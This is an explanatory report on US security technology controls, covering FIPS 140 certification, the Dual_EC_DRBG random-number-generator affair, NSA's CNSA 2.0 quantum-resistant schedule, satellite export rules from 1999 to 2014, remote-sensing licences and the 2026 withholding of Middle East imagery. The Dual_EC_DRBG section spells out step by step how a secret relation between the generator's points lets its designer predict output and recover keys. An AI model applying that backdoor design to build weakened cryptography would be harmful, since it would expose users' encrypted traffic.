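The programme stopped taking most new submissions under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, in April 2022. Agencies could still buy modules with existing FIPS 140-2 certificates until 21 September 2026. Under NIST's transition plan, those certificates then moved to a historical list, and agencies could use the modules only in existing systems.

Placing a module on the historical list does not revoke its certificate. Potter (2017), in *The CMVP Historical Validation List Is Here with a Vengeance*, explained that agencies should assess the risk of keeping such a module but not include it in a new procurement. A vendor with only a FIPS 140-2 certificate could therefore keep its federal customers' existing systems running but could not use the certificate to win new sales.

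The change also affects defence contractors that must protect government information on their own networks. Allison warned in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that historical certificates would weaken contractors' evidence in a security audit. A further stage of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors was due to take effect on 10 November, seven weeks after the change.

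Two months after the change, products from Cisco, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks were among those still in the FIPS 140-3 queue. These companies may have certificates for other versions, so agencies may still have been buying from them. It is too early to say how many sales the change prevented.

### Certified software or repaired software

The best-known problem with FIPS 140 is that a certificate applies to an exact version of a module, as Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* notes. When a vendor fixes a security flaw inside the module, the certificate does not cover the new version. Until the programme validates the fix, a buyer has to choose between the certified version with its known flaw and the repaired but uncertified one.

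Validated products can still have flaws. In September 2012 NIST's *Notices* reported that an outsider had found an error in a validated module from OpenSSL, a widely used free encryption library. With some inputs, the module might fail to protect part of a message against alteration. In 2017 researchers found that certified Infineon chips generated RSA keys that an attacker could break with enough computing time.

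Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, offers customers one set of packages with exactly the modules that the programme validated and another that adds security fixes before revalidation. The programme also has a shorter procedure for fixes to publicly known vulnerabilities. In 2025 FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies, adopted a policy that gives providers more freedom to use patched versions of validated modules.

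Repairs should be tested because they can introduce new flaws. In 2006 a maintainer of the Debian operating system changed OpenSSL to remove a warning and accidentally left it with only 32,768 possible starting values for many kinds of key. Nobody noticed for almost two years. But a long wait for revalidation leaves agencies exposed to flaws that attackers already know about, and this usually seems the greater danger. Approving small repairs quickly would do more for security than strictly requiring agencies to use the certified version.

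### Dual_EC_DRBG

Testing a module against a standard also gives little protection if the standard is unsafe. Encryption needs random numbers that an attacker cannot predict. In 2006, NIST published a standard with four methods for generating them. One method, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It was far slower than the others, and cryptographers had already found a slight bias in its output.

The generator uses two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is infeasible. Whoever chose the points could have built in a back door as follows.

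1. The generator holds a secret number *s*. It multiplies *Q* by *s*, takes one coordinate of the result, drops 16 bits and outputs the rest.
2. It multiplies *P* by *s* and uses one coordinate of that result as its next secret number.
3. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. From one output, that person can try all 65,536 values of the missing bits and recover the point *sQ*.
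4. Multiplying that point by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*. This reveals the next secret number, and with it all later output, including any encryption keys.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this weakness in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone of knowing *d*, and nobody can tell from the two points whether someone does. NIST left the generator in the standard. The obvious defence was for developers to create their own points, which the standard allowed, but in 2013 Steve Marquess of the OpenSSL project reported that a module had to use the published ones to pass FIPS 140 validation.

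RSA Security had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default random number generator in its BSAFE software library in 2004, before NIST approved it. In December 2013 Reuters reported that NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default, and that NSA had cited the generator's early use in arguing for NIST's approval. RSA denied that it had knowingly put a back door in its products. OpenSSL added the generator to its validated module because a customer asked for it, but a bug that the validation tests had missed made OpenSSL's version unusable in practice.

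In September 2013 the New York Times reported that documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden pointed to a deliberate weakness in the standard. That month NIST advised against using the generator. It removed the generator from a draft revision in April 2014 and published the final revision in June 2015. NSA has not admitted to a back door, and nobody has published the number *d*. However, the design, the documents and the payment are strong evidence that the back door was intentional.

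Other attackers could exploit the design. Juniper Networks used Dual_EC_DRBG in its NetScreen firewalls, with its own value for *Q*. In 2012 intruders changed that value in Juniper's source code, and the company did not disclose the unauthorised code until December 2015. Researchers who examined the firewalls found that anyone who knew the secret behind the new value could decrypt traffic on the firewalls' private networks.

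The Dual_EC_DRBG affair damaged confidence in American standards more than it reduced demand for certificates. In 2014 outside experts told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge NSA's advice independently, though the law still requires NIST to consult NSA. In 2018 the International Organization for Standardization dropped two NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, after experts from several countries, including American allies, objected partly because of Dual_EC_DRBG. Vendors continued to seek FIPS 140 validation because federal agencies still required it.

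### Stricter rules for national security systems

NSA sets further requirements for national security systems, which include classified networks, weapons and military command systems. Its Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite (CNSA) lists the algorithms that commercial products in these systems may use. The second version, CNSA 2.0, replaces the two main kinds of public-key encryption, RSA and elliptic curves, because a large quantum computer could break both. NSA (2024) says longer keys for either will not solve the problem.

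No quantum computer can yet break widely used public-key encryption, but an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. Stern (2026), who leads NSA's work on quantum resistance, explains that CNSA 2.0 therefore requires ML-KEM-1024 for establishing keys and ML-DSA-87 for digital signatures in general use. These are the strongest versions of two standards that NIST chose through an open international competition.

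From January 2027, new commercial equipment for national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms, as NSA (2026) repeated in October. NSA can set a different date for a particular type of product. It also grants waivers and lets some previously validated products stay approved until their validation ends.

Many of these products also need an evaluation by the National Information Assurance Partnership, which NSA runs. *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*, by the testing laboratory atsec, gives the partnership's timetable and the dates in a June 2026 executive order on other federal systems.

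| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms; the partnership accepts only products that meet at least CNSA 1.0 for evaluation |
| 1 January 2028 | The partnership accepts only products that meet CNSA 2.0 in full |
| 2030 | Equipment that cannot support the new algorithms must leave national security systems; the most important other federal systems must use them to establish keys by the end of the year |
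| 2031 | All national security systems should be quantum-resistant; the most important other federal systems must use the new algorithms for signatures by the end of the year |

In 2027, the partnership will therefore still evaluate some products that lack the new algorithms. Passing the evaluation may not be enough for a vendor to win a sale.

In November 2026 Anthropic published AI-generated results on lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on. One result is a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems much faster than expected as the problems grow. But the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that using it against even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than earlier attacks need. The group,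 a new panel of cryptographers, expected the attack to improve. It advised buyers to continue the transition, use the highest security level they could, combine schemes based on different mathematics and make them easy to replace. NIST (2026) remained confident in its standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans. NSA (2026) also called for faster action, citing discoveries by AI companies that affect systems now in use, but its announcement did not name the lattice results. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that the January 2027 deadline had not changed. CNSA 2.0 already required the highest security levels.

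## Communications satellites on the munitions list, 1999 to 2014

In 1996 President Clinton moved encryption and commercial communications satellites from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls. In response to reports that American engineers had helped China repair its rockets, Congress reversed the decision on satellites but not the one on encryption. Satellites went back on the munitions list in March 1999 and stayed there until 2014.

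American companies built most of the world's communications satellites in the 1990s but often launched them abroad. The United States had relied on the space shuttle for launches until the Challenger disaster of 1986, and two years later the Reagan administration agreed to let China launch American-built satellites. China's Long March rockets were cheap but unreliable. Failures in December 1992 and January 1995 each destroyed a satellite built by Hughes. On 15 February 1996, a new Long March model tipped over as it left the pad at Xichang and hit a hillside 22 seconds later, destroying the Loral-built Intelsat 708 satellite and much of a nearby village. China reported six deaths, while other estimates were about 100.

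### What the engineers told China

After the Intelsat crash, insurers wanted an independent review before they would cover more Chinese launches. China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state launch company, asked a Loral vice president, Wah Lim, to chair it. Lim recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and Daimler-Benz Aerospace, along with several retired experts. They met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing in April and May 1996 without an export licence or a government monitor present.

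The review concerned the inertial measurement unit, the part of the guidance system that senses which way the rocket is pointing.

1. Chinese investigators had blamed a broken wire in the unit's inner frame.
2. The reviewers thought that this did not fully explain the data from the flight. They named two other possible faults, one of them in a part called the follow-up frame, and recommended testing all three. They also advised stricter quality control and backups for critical parts.
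3. Loral faxed a draft of the report to China on 7 May and the final version on 10 May, before any American official had reviewed it.
4. Chinese engineers ran the tests and dropped their first explanation. In October they traced the crash to failing wire connections in the follow-up frame.

A Pentagon export analyst learned of the review from a trade newspaper a few days after the fax, and the State Department ordered both companies to stop. Loral maintained in 1998 that China had found the fault, a "low-tech" solder joint, on its own, which is hard to reconcile with the change of diagnosis. An interagency team concluded that year that the reviewers might have helped China find the cause sooner. The team worried most about Chinese engineers learning how Western engineers diagnose failures, since they could use the same methods on missiles.

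Hughes had given more extensive help after the 1995 failure. *China* (Kan, 2003), a chronology for Congress, describes the Pentagon's findings. Over about six months, Hughes engineers showed their Chinese counterparts how to better calculate how a rocket and its satellite shake each other in flight. They also exposed serious flaws in China's model of the air loads on the fairing, the nose cone that covers the satellite. A Commerce Department licensing officer approved the release of Hughes's report without consulting the Pentagon or the State Department.

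### The Cox Committee and its critics

In June 1998 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 10 to set up an investigation by a committee under Republican congressman Christopher Cox. The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously approved its report and published a declassified version in May 1999. They concluded that Hughes and Loral had broken export law, made Chinese rockets more reliable and given China information useful for future missiles. They rejected a separate suspicion that Motorola had designed a Chinese device for releasing several satellites. Some feared China could adapt the device to release several warheads. The National Security Agency told the committee that two encryption boards lost in the Intelsat crash posed no risk to other satellites.

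The case for military harm rested on the shared origins of China's rockets and missiles. The CIA compared eleven kinds of technology in the two and found six the same and four similar, with only the warhead unique to missiles. But John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) pointed out that the Long March rockets were longer than the related missile, flexed more and carried much bigger nose cones. Hughes's advice on nose cones and vibration would therefore have been less useful for missiles than for launching satellites. The Pentagon thought this advice had probably not changed the military balance, though it had not studied whether the Chinese armed forces used it. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said the transfers had improved Chinese missiles "only incrementally".

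Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, specialists at Stanford University, found the committee's language inflammatory and some of its allegations poorly supported. One of them, Lewis Franklin, argued in the Los Angeles Times (*The China Spy Scandal That Never Was*) that reliable Chinese rockets also served American interests, because they mostly launched American satellites and had helped American companies dominate the Asian market. China's reply, which the FAS put online as *Clumsy Distortion of the Facts* (1999), accused the committee of making a fuss over the inquiries into launch failures.

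The evidence that the companies gave unlicensed help is strong, and China reported 27 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and the end of 2002. But nobody has shown publicly that the help produced a better missile. The committee warned that China could have as many as 1,000 warheads on long-range missiles by 2015 if it aggressively pursued multiple-warhead missiles. Outside estimates for that year put China's entire nuclear arsenal at about 260 warheads.

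### What the 1999 rules required

Congress acted before the committee had finished. In October 1998 Clinton signed the defence act for fiscal 1999, which returned control over satellite exports to the State Department (Arms Control Today, *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*). He promised to limit the damage to legitimate satellite exports when agencies carried out the new rules (White House, 1998). Lamb's *Satellites, Security, and Scandal* (2005) attributes the transfer to three disputes that happened to coincide: one over how closely to engage with China, one between the State and Commerce Departments over who should issue licences, and one between congressional Republicans and a president facing impeachment.

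*Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522* put all commercial satellites on the munitions list from 15 March 1999. It added conditions for launches outside NATO countries and other major allies. The company needed a technology control plan approved by the Secretary of Defense and a second plan for encryption approved by the head of the National Security Agency. It had to notify the Pentagon before every meeting with the launch provider. Pentagon staff monitored the technical discussions, the preparation of the satellite and the launch itself, at the company's expense. If the rocket failed, the company's engineers needed a State Department licence to join the inquiry, so a review like Lim's would have been illegal without one. Pentagon monitors had to follow the inquiry too.

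Exports to allies were exempt from these extra conditions but were still subject to the munitions list. An American manufacturer bidding for a French operator's order needed a technical assistance agreement from the State Department before it could discuss the design in detail. Companies reported needing these agreements for sales meetings, telephone calls and talks with insurers. One company complained that it had to give 45 days' notice before overseas meetings that required a monitor, even in Europe. It said monitoring could add more than $300,000 to a programme's cost, enough to lose the contract.

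The State Department also applied the law broadly. Congress had listed the "related items" it meant, such as fuel, test equipment and replacement parts. In *Written Testimony for Pierre Chao* (2009), Chao says that in practice the department treated every component as a munition, even a simple bolt, and that people involved in drafting the law said they had not intended this. According to a passage quoted by Lamb, foreign companies that already operated American satellites in orbit also had to apply for agreements.

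### The settlements

The State Department settled civil charges against three groups of companies over their work with China. The Justice Department ended its criminal investigations of Loral and Hughes without prosecuting either.

| Company | Year | Total | Payment to the government | Spending on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 2000 | $13 million | $8 million | $5 million |
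| Loral | 2002 | $20 million | $14 million | At least $6 million |
| Hughes and Boeing | 2003 | $32 million | $20 million | $12 million, including $4 million already spent |

Loral neither admitted nor denied the charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000, faced 123 charges and acknowledged that such help could harm national security. The State Department had criticised the two companies for failing, unlike Loral, to take the violations seriously.

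Lockheed's case concerned a 50-page assessment of a Chinese rocket motor. The Pentagon blacked out all but five pages, but the State Department said Lockheed had already sent unedited copies to a satellite operator in Hong Kong. The department considered even the edited version a violation. Lockheed replied that it had a Commerce Department licence for the work. Hughes had also relied on Commerce's approval of its 1995 report. The Los Angeles Times' *The System Takes Heat for Possible Transfer of Secrets* reported that Commerce's licences for three satellites had not required a Pentagon monitor, and that Hughes and Loral said they had never hidden their work. Because approval from one department did not protect a company from another, manufacturers had good reason to ask the State Department about almost everything after 1999.

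### Lost sales and the cost of compliance

The best data come from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). The Commerce Department sent a compulsory questionnaire to 274 space companies and business units and received 202 usable answers. The questionnaire covered only 2003 to 2006, so the study used industry revenue figures and government launch records to compare companies' sales before and after 1999.

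Respondents attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales over the four years to arms export licensing, an average of $588 million a year. This was only about 1 per cent of the industry's total revenue, most of which came from American customers, but roughly 17 per cent of its foreign sales. The companies estimated these losses themselves and had an interest in looser rules, but the figure leaves out buyers who never approached an American company because of the rules.

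The State Department refused only about 1 per cent of the companies' applications. Delay mattered more than refusal, as it had with encryption in the early 1990s. The average wait for a technical assistance agreement rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006, and a company could not take part in detailed bidding until it had one. Large sales also required notice to Congress, which one company said could add six to nine months. Congress would not consider a sale without a signed contract, but some foreign customers would not sign until Congress had approved it.

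Compliance cost the industry an average of $49 million a year, mostly in salaries and legal fees. This came to about 1 per cent of foreign sales for the large companies that sold finished satellites, launches and services, but nearly 8 per cent for makers of simpler parts and materials. These smaller suppliers earned an average profit margin of 5.6 per cent on their space business in 2006, so exporting could lose them money. Sixteen per cent of all companies surveyed had decided not to apply for licences in future.

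The deemed-export rule also affected hiring, and one large company said it had stopped recruiting foreign nationals. But the industry's workforce grew by 22 per cent between 2003 and 2006, and no company reported layoffs because of export controls.

A working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reached similar conclusions in 2008. Chao, one of its chairs, told Congress that small suppliers were suffering most and withdrawing from foreign markets. The group also thought the controls might have encouraged other countries to develop space technology they would otherwise have bought from the United States. It drew on the Commerce and Air Force data, so its findings are an expert interpretation of much the same evidence.

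### Satellites without American parts

The arms regulations (ITAR) still apply to a listed component after it is built into a foreign product, so a European manufacturer that used one such American part could not expect permission to launch its satellite in China. Some manufacturers began to replace American components and advertise their products as "ITAR-free".

More than a third of the companies in the Air Force Research Laboratory survey said that such products had affected them. Some said that the European Space Agency had told European companies to find suppliers outside the United States and had paid to develop substitutes. Engineers redesigned one star tracker, which works out a satellite's orientation from the stars, to replace its American components with French ones. Some governments accepted bids only for products without American-controlled parts.

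The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *United States Space Policy* names Thales of France and Finmeccanica of Italy as builders of satellites without American parts. China could launch these satellites. It bid up to 40 per cent below Western prices to launch one for the operator Eutelsat, and the satellite flew on a Long March rocket in 2011.

The ITAR-free label was not always accurate. In 2013 the American chip maker Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million settlement with the State Department after exporting radiation-resistant parts without the required licences. Thales Alenia Space, the two European companies' joint venture, had used parts that its American suppliers had described as free of arms controls, and it gave up its ITAR-free line. Removing every controlled part was evidently difficult, even for a company with a strong commercial reason to do so.

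### How much of the decline the rules caused

The American share of the market fell on each of the laboratory's three measures.

| American share | Before the change | 1999 to 2001 | 2002 to 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from building satellites | 63% (1996 to 1998) | 52% | 42% |
| All commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994 to 1998) | 79% | 65% |
| Those in geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994 to 1998) | 66% | 62% |

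The last row is the most reliable. A geostationary satellite stays above the same point on the equator, and at the time a typical one was large, expensive and ordered singly. The second row includes the low-orbit networks Iridium and Globalstar, for which American companies built dozens of satellites in the late 1990s. American dominance would have shrunk when those orders ended, regardless of the export rules. The revenue figures include government satellites and also depend on exchange rates. The dollar weakened after 2002, which raised the dollar value of European sales even where no orders had moved to European companies.

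In geostationary orbit, six points of the ten-point decline came between 1999 and 2001. Satellites take several years to build, and customers had ordered many of those launched in that period before the rules changed, so the new rules can't explain much of this drop. The other four points are a better guide to the rules' effect, although Europe's growing strength could account for some of them.

Lamb also mentions unfavourable exchange rates and European governments' support for their space industries. The strong dollar hurt American exporters around 2000, but it can't explain losses after the dollar fell. European support is a more convincing rival explanation. European governments invested directly in building commercial satellites, and manufacturers there introduced three new satellite platforms in the five years before the 2007 study, while American manufacturers had introduced none since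 1999.

The telecoms slump of the early 2000s, which is often blamed as well, left American factories with too little work, but worldwide revenue from satellite manufacturing stayed roughly flat over the decade. A slump that hit every manufacturer would not by itself have moved business from America to Europe. Meanwhile, American launch companies' share of the commercial market fell from 40 to 20 per cent, which the laboratory attributed mainly to price competition and the end of the low-orbit orders.

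The rules probably accelerated a decline that had already begun, and they did the most harm to small exporters. The Aerospace Industries Association put lost satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009 at $21 billion, according to SpaceMart's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). That is about $2 billion a year, more than three times what companies had reported to the Commerce Department. The association was lobbying for reform, and its figure looks too high unless most of the difference comes from buyers who never asked for an American bid.

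The benefits are harder to measure. The controls ended informal help with Chinese rockets and, together with sanctions over China's missile sales, kept American satellites off those rockets. China still built its own communications satellites, and launched one for Venezuela in October 2008. Chao conceded that the controls might have slowed other countries or raised their costs. Lamb concluded that they offered few advantages that outweighed the harm to industry. Lamb's conclusion seems right for ordinary satellites sold to allies. The case for supervising engineers who investigate a failed Chinese rocket is much stronger, but Congress could have required that supervision without putting every commercial satellite on the munitions list.

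### The return to Commerce controls

The CSIS group had recommended keeping critical technologies on the munitions list and moving ordinary communications satellites off it. The president could not make this change alone because the 1999 rules were set by statute. In the defence act for fiscal 2010, Congress asked the Pentagon and the State Department to assess the risks of a change. The two departments reported in April 2012 that most communications satellites, many of their components and some less capable imaging satellites could move to the Commerce Department's controls without harming national security. By then, similar technology was widely available abroad.

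In the defence act that Barack Obama signed on 2 January 2013, Congress gave the president back the power to decide whether satellites stayed on the munitions list. The State and Commerce Departments published the new rules in May 2014. The rules for certain radiation-resistant chips took effect in June and most of the others in November. The State Department kept control of some advanced components, satellites with specified military or intelligence functions, and the more capable imaging satellites, whose operators also need separate licences to collect and sell pictures. Commercial communications satellites and most satellite parts moved to a new category on the Commerce list.

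Exporters still needed a Commerce licence for most destinations, but an exception covered sales to 36 mostly allied countries if the buyer accepted certain conditions. A foreign satellite with a small proportion of American parts from the new category no longer needed American permission for most sales. It is hard to tell how much business this brought back, because worldwide orders for large geostationary satellites fell sharply within three years.

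Little changed for China. The 2013 act prohibited exports of the transferred satellites and parts to China, North Korea and countries on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. It also banned launching them there or on those governments' rockets. The president can waive the ban case by case, after finding that an export is in the national interest and notifying Congress. The usual allowance for a small share of American content does not apply to China, so a single part from the new category can still prevent a European satellite from launching on a Long March rocket.

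## Satellite images and satellite links: licences and purchase conditions

A company that photographs the Earth from orbit needs a US licence for the service itself, in addition to any export approval for its satellites. The US government, which issues the licence, is also the industry's largest customer. It can legally order companies to stop taking or selling pictures, but in the best-known cases since 2001 it has used purchases and informal requests instead. The Pentagon also buys large quantities of satellite communications from private operators, and the main controls on that trade are rules about whom it may buy from.

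### The licence to take pictures

Congress opened the imaging business to private companies with the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992. The act lets the Secretary of Commerce license private imaging satellites. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, handles the applications. The Secretary of Defense determines which conditions national security requires, and the Secretary of State does the same for foreign policy.

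By March 1994, French and Russian suppliers were already selling satellite pictures. That month President Clinton issued a policy that favoured licences for satellites no better than those available, or planned, on the world market. A few weeks later the Commerce Department licensed Lockheed to sell pictures with a resolution of one metre, meaning each pixel covers a square of ground one metre wide. The satellite, Ikonos, reached orbit in 1999.

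The licences limited how sharp the pictures could be. Halving the width of a pixel gives four times as many pixels for the same area, which can make a blurred vehicle recognisable. For years, American companies could sell pictures sharper than 50 centimetres per pixel only to the government and approved customers. In 2014 the Commerce Department lowered the limit to 25 centimetres. A separate 1996 law prohibits American companies from selling pictures of Israel that are sharper than those commercially available from other sources.

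The 1994 policy also let the government interrupt a company's normal business during a crisis, a power known as shutter control. Under the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the government could restrict images to itself and to recipients it approved. A company might therefore continue to photograph a war zone for the military while its other customers received nothing. News organisations argued that such an order would be censorship before publication, which American courts rarely allow. This argument has not been tested in court, because the government appears never to have issued a formal order.

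### Licences that depend on the competition

Restricting the satellite images an American company can sell achieves little if a foreign company sells the same ones. The Commerce Department rewrote its rules in 2020 to reflect this. The current text, eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), sorts satellites into three tiers by who else offers substantially the same data.

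| Tier | Who already offers the same data | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company or person without a US licence, such as a foreign operator | Basic conditions, including the limit on pictures of Israel |
| 2 | Only US licence holders | The company must also obey orders to limit collection or sales temporarily |
| 3 | Nobody | The same as Tier 2, plus any temporary conditions that the Secretary of Defense or State requires |

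Data counts as substantially the same if a buyer could use one product in place of the other. Resolution, the colours the sensor records and how often the satellite returns to the same place all matter. A satellite moves to a lower tier when foreign competitors catch up, and it cannot move up unless the company asks to change its licence. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership*, the rule also removed most resolution limits and barred the government from adding conditions to a licence after issuing it.

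Companies in Tiers 2 and 3 must be ready for a shutdown order at any time. They must name a contact person and be able to protect their links with 256-bit encryption approved by NIST. Only the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State, or someone acting in either post, can decide on an order, and the decision must describe the interest at risk. Under an agreement between the departments, restrictions should cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary, and officials should consider milder measures such as delaying or blurring the images.

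Before adding a temporary condition to a Tier 3 licence, the Commerce Department must consider whether the risk is specific and compelling and whether a milder measure would work. This gives companies limited protection, because the department must accept the conclusions of the Secretary of Defense or State on these points. If it disagrees, it has to take the dispute to a series of committees and ultimately to the president. The time limit protects companies better, because a temporary condition expires within a year of the government first obtaining data good enough to judge the satellite, unless the department extends it. The department can do so twice, and any longer extension needs a personal request from the Secretary of Defense or State.

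The first set of Tier 3 conditions expired in July 2023. The Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* reports that NOAA removed 39 conditions, including all those on one common type of radar satellite. For certain other kinds of imaging, NOAA reduced the restricted area to less than 1 per cent of the Earth's surface. It kept a few conditions at the request of the Secretary of Defense, who must justify them again every year. The average time to issue a licence had fallen from 48 days in 2020 to 14 days.

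The change immediately allowed Umbra, an American radar operator, to sell pictures with a resolution of 16 centimetres instead of 25, according to SpaceNews. The sharper pictures contain about 2.4 times as much detail for the same area. Umbra's satellites could already take them, but the old condition had prevented the company from selling them.

The 2020 rule is better designed than the 40-bit encryption limit of the 1990s because its imaging limits loosen as foreign satellites improve. *Eyes Wide Open*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended keeping the rules and buying more commercial images. But the rule gives the government no power to issue shutdown orders to Tier 1 companies. That makes sense if foreign competitors would keep selling during a war, but less sense if they are in allied countries that would agree to halt sales.

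### Buying every picture of Afghanistan

When the United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, Ikonos was the only commercial satellite that could take pictures at one-metre resolution. The licence held by its operator, Space Imaging, allowed the government to restrict imaging, a power known as shutter control. The Pentagon's mapping agency instead bought exclusive rights to all Ikonos pictures of the war zone. The first month cost about $1.9 million, and the satellite-tracking site KeepTrack gives the same figure for the initial coverage. The agency let the arrangement lapse in early December.

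The price was tiny compared with the cost of the war. The agency did not have to justify an order or defend one in court, and Space Imaging earned money instead of losing customers. Newspapers and aid groups could not buy the pictures, just as they could not have under a government order. But the method depended on a single seller. QuickBird, a competitor's satellite that took sharper images, reached orbit less than two weeks after the bombing began, and dozens of companies and governments now operate satellites that can photograph the same place.

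The survival of imaging companies also depended on government purchases. In 2004 Space Imaging lost a competition for a large government contract to a smaller rival, ORBIMAGE, which then bought it and became GeoEye. When the government cut GeoEye's funding in 2012, the company merged with DigitalGlobe, its only American competitor in the highest-resolution images. The merged company later became Maxar, whose imaging business now trades as Vantor. All these companies had licences, but they had built their satellites for a market in which a cut in one customer's budget could put them out of business.

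In March 2025 the government used its role as a buyer to restrict an ally's access to satellite pictures. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the mapping agency's successor, buys commercial pictures and shares them with partner governments through an online service run by Maxar. After President Trump suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, the agency suspended Ukrainian accounts there. Maxar's own sales contracts were not affected. The interruption was short, because Washington restored its help after talks with Ukraine on 11 March. Ukraine also had radar pictures from the Finnish company Iceye, through access that a Ukrainian charity had bought in 2022. Even so, a country that gets its pictures free through another government's subscription can lose them even if the satellite company's licence and policy do not change.

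### The request to withhold images in 2026

The largest restriction so far came during the American and Israeli war with Iran in 2026. Planet Labs, a California company with a large fleet of imaging satellites, first delayed pictures of the region by 96 hours and then, in March, by 14 days, according to The American Bazaar (2026). On 4 April it told customers that it would indefinitely withhold pictures taken from 9 March onward. The company's email, quoted in The Free Press Journal, said the government had asked all imaging companies to do this "voluntarily".

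Vantor also restricted pictures of parts of the Middle East. It told Space.com that it had not acted on a specific government request, as Gohd reported in *'It probably will start a precedent'*. The researcher Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs wrote in the New York Times that the restrictions extended to Gaza and southern Lebanon. Militarnyi's summary of their article, *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), also reports Ballinger's view that the companies cooperate because the government is their biggest customer.

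Planet also said the earlier 14-day delay was meant to stop adversaries from using its pictures to attack the United States and its allies, according to Reuters' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026). A company might well make that choice without pressure. But a supplier that hopes to renew its government contracts has a strong commercial reason to agree to that government's requests, even if nobody mentions the contracts.

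For officials, a request has several advantages over a formal order. It can cover Tier 1 satellites, for which the licence rules provide no order. No cabinet secretary has to sign it or explain which interest is at risk, and it is not subject to the rule limiting orders to the smallest area and shortest time. An indefinite restriction across much of the Middle East would have been hard to reconcile with that rule.

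The case for withholding images is stronger when they are recent. A recent image can show an attacker where aircraft are parked or whether the last missile hit its target. Officials and members of Congress suspected that Iran was using commercial images in this way. In May, however, the Columbia Journalism Review reported that there was no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company. The lack of evidence does not prove that they had not. Still, a delay of a few days or weeks would probably have provided much of the protection with less harm to everyone else.

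Foreign suppliers weakened the restriction further. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, some of them Chinese, quickly offered pictures of the places American companies had stopped covering. Iran's state-affiliated media also published satellite pictures. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that the Washington Post used 128 of these to document damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at American military sites. The newspaper checked 109 of the pictures against lower-resolution images from a European public satellite programme. Reporters could still find much of the damage, but they had to start with pictures that Iranian media had chosen to release.

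Some foreign suppliers cooperated with Washington. Kelevitch reports that by mid-July, after an American diplomatic request, the EU's export controls had delayed pictures of the Gulf of Oman. The United Arab Emirates now operates five radar satellites with 25-centimetre resolution, which it built with Iceye. Kelevitch argues that Gulf states trying to escape American control have partly exchanged it for dependence on Finnish export policy, Chinese launches and Turkish priorities. The Emirati joint venture with Iceye dates from 2024, before the war, but the war gave other governments in the region a good reason to want their own satellites.

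SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet was restoring its Middle East images by 5 July. Access was still partial in November. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate imaging companies that work with the government. If the plan turns such requests into contract terms, companies will know what they have agreed to, but officials will have a permanent way around the limits in the licence rules.

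### Who may sell satellite links to the Pentagon

In 2012 the Pentagon paid about $10 million for a one-year lease of capacity on Apstar-7 to serve American forces in Africa. The communications satellite's operator was mostly owned by the Chinese state. Officials said that no other satellite offered the coverage and capacity they needed, and that encryption protected the messages. Encryption would not, however, have prevented the operator from cutting off the service or observing when and where American forces used it. Members of Congress objected when they learned of the lease in 2013.

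Congress responded with what is now section 2279 of title 10 of the US Code, which excludes companies based on ownership and risk, without needing to name them. The Pentagon may not buy satellite services from a foreign company if it reasonably believes that a listed government owns enough of the company to affect how the satellites operate. The listed countries are China, North Korea, Russia and any country that the United States designates as a state sponsor of terrorism. The Pentagon also may not sign a contract that would create an unacceptable cybersecurity risk. Congress later extended the ban to services from most newer satellites that a listed country built or launched. The Pentagon can make exceptions for national security if it notifies Congress.

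The launch provision affects foreign operators that have never exported anything from the United States. An operator can lose its Pentagon business by launching a satellite on a Chinese rocket, even if the satellite has no American parts. An operator with few American military customers may still prefer the cheaper rocket.

Ownership is weak evidence of whether a network is secure. Viasat, an American company, would have passed any test for Chinese or Russian ownership. But on 24 February 2022, an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers broke into the ground network of its KA-SAT satellite. They entered through a badly configured remote-access system and disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe, including some that the Ukrainian military used.

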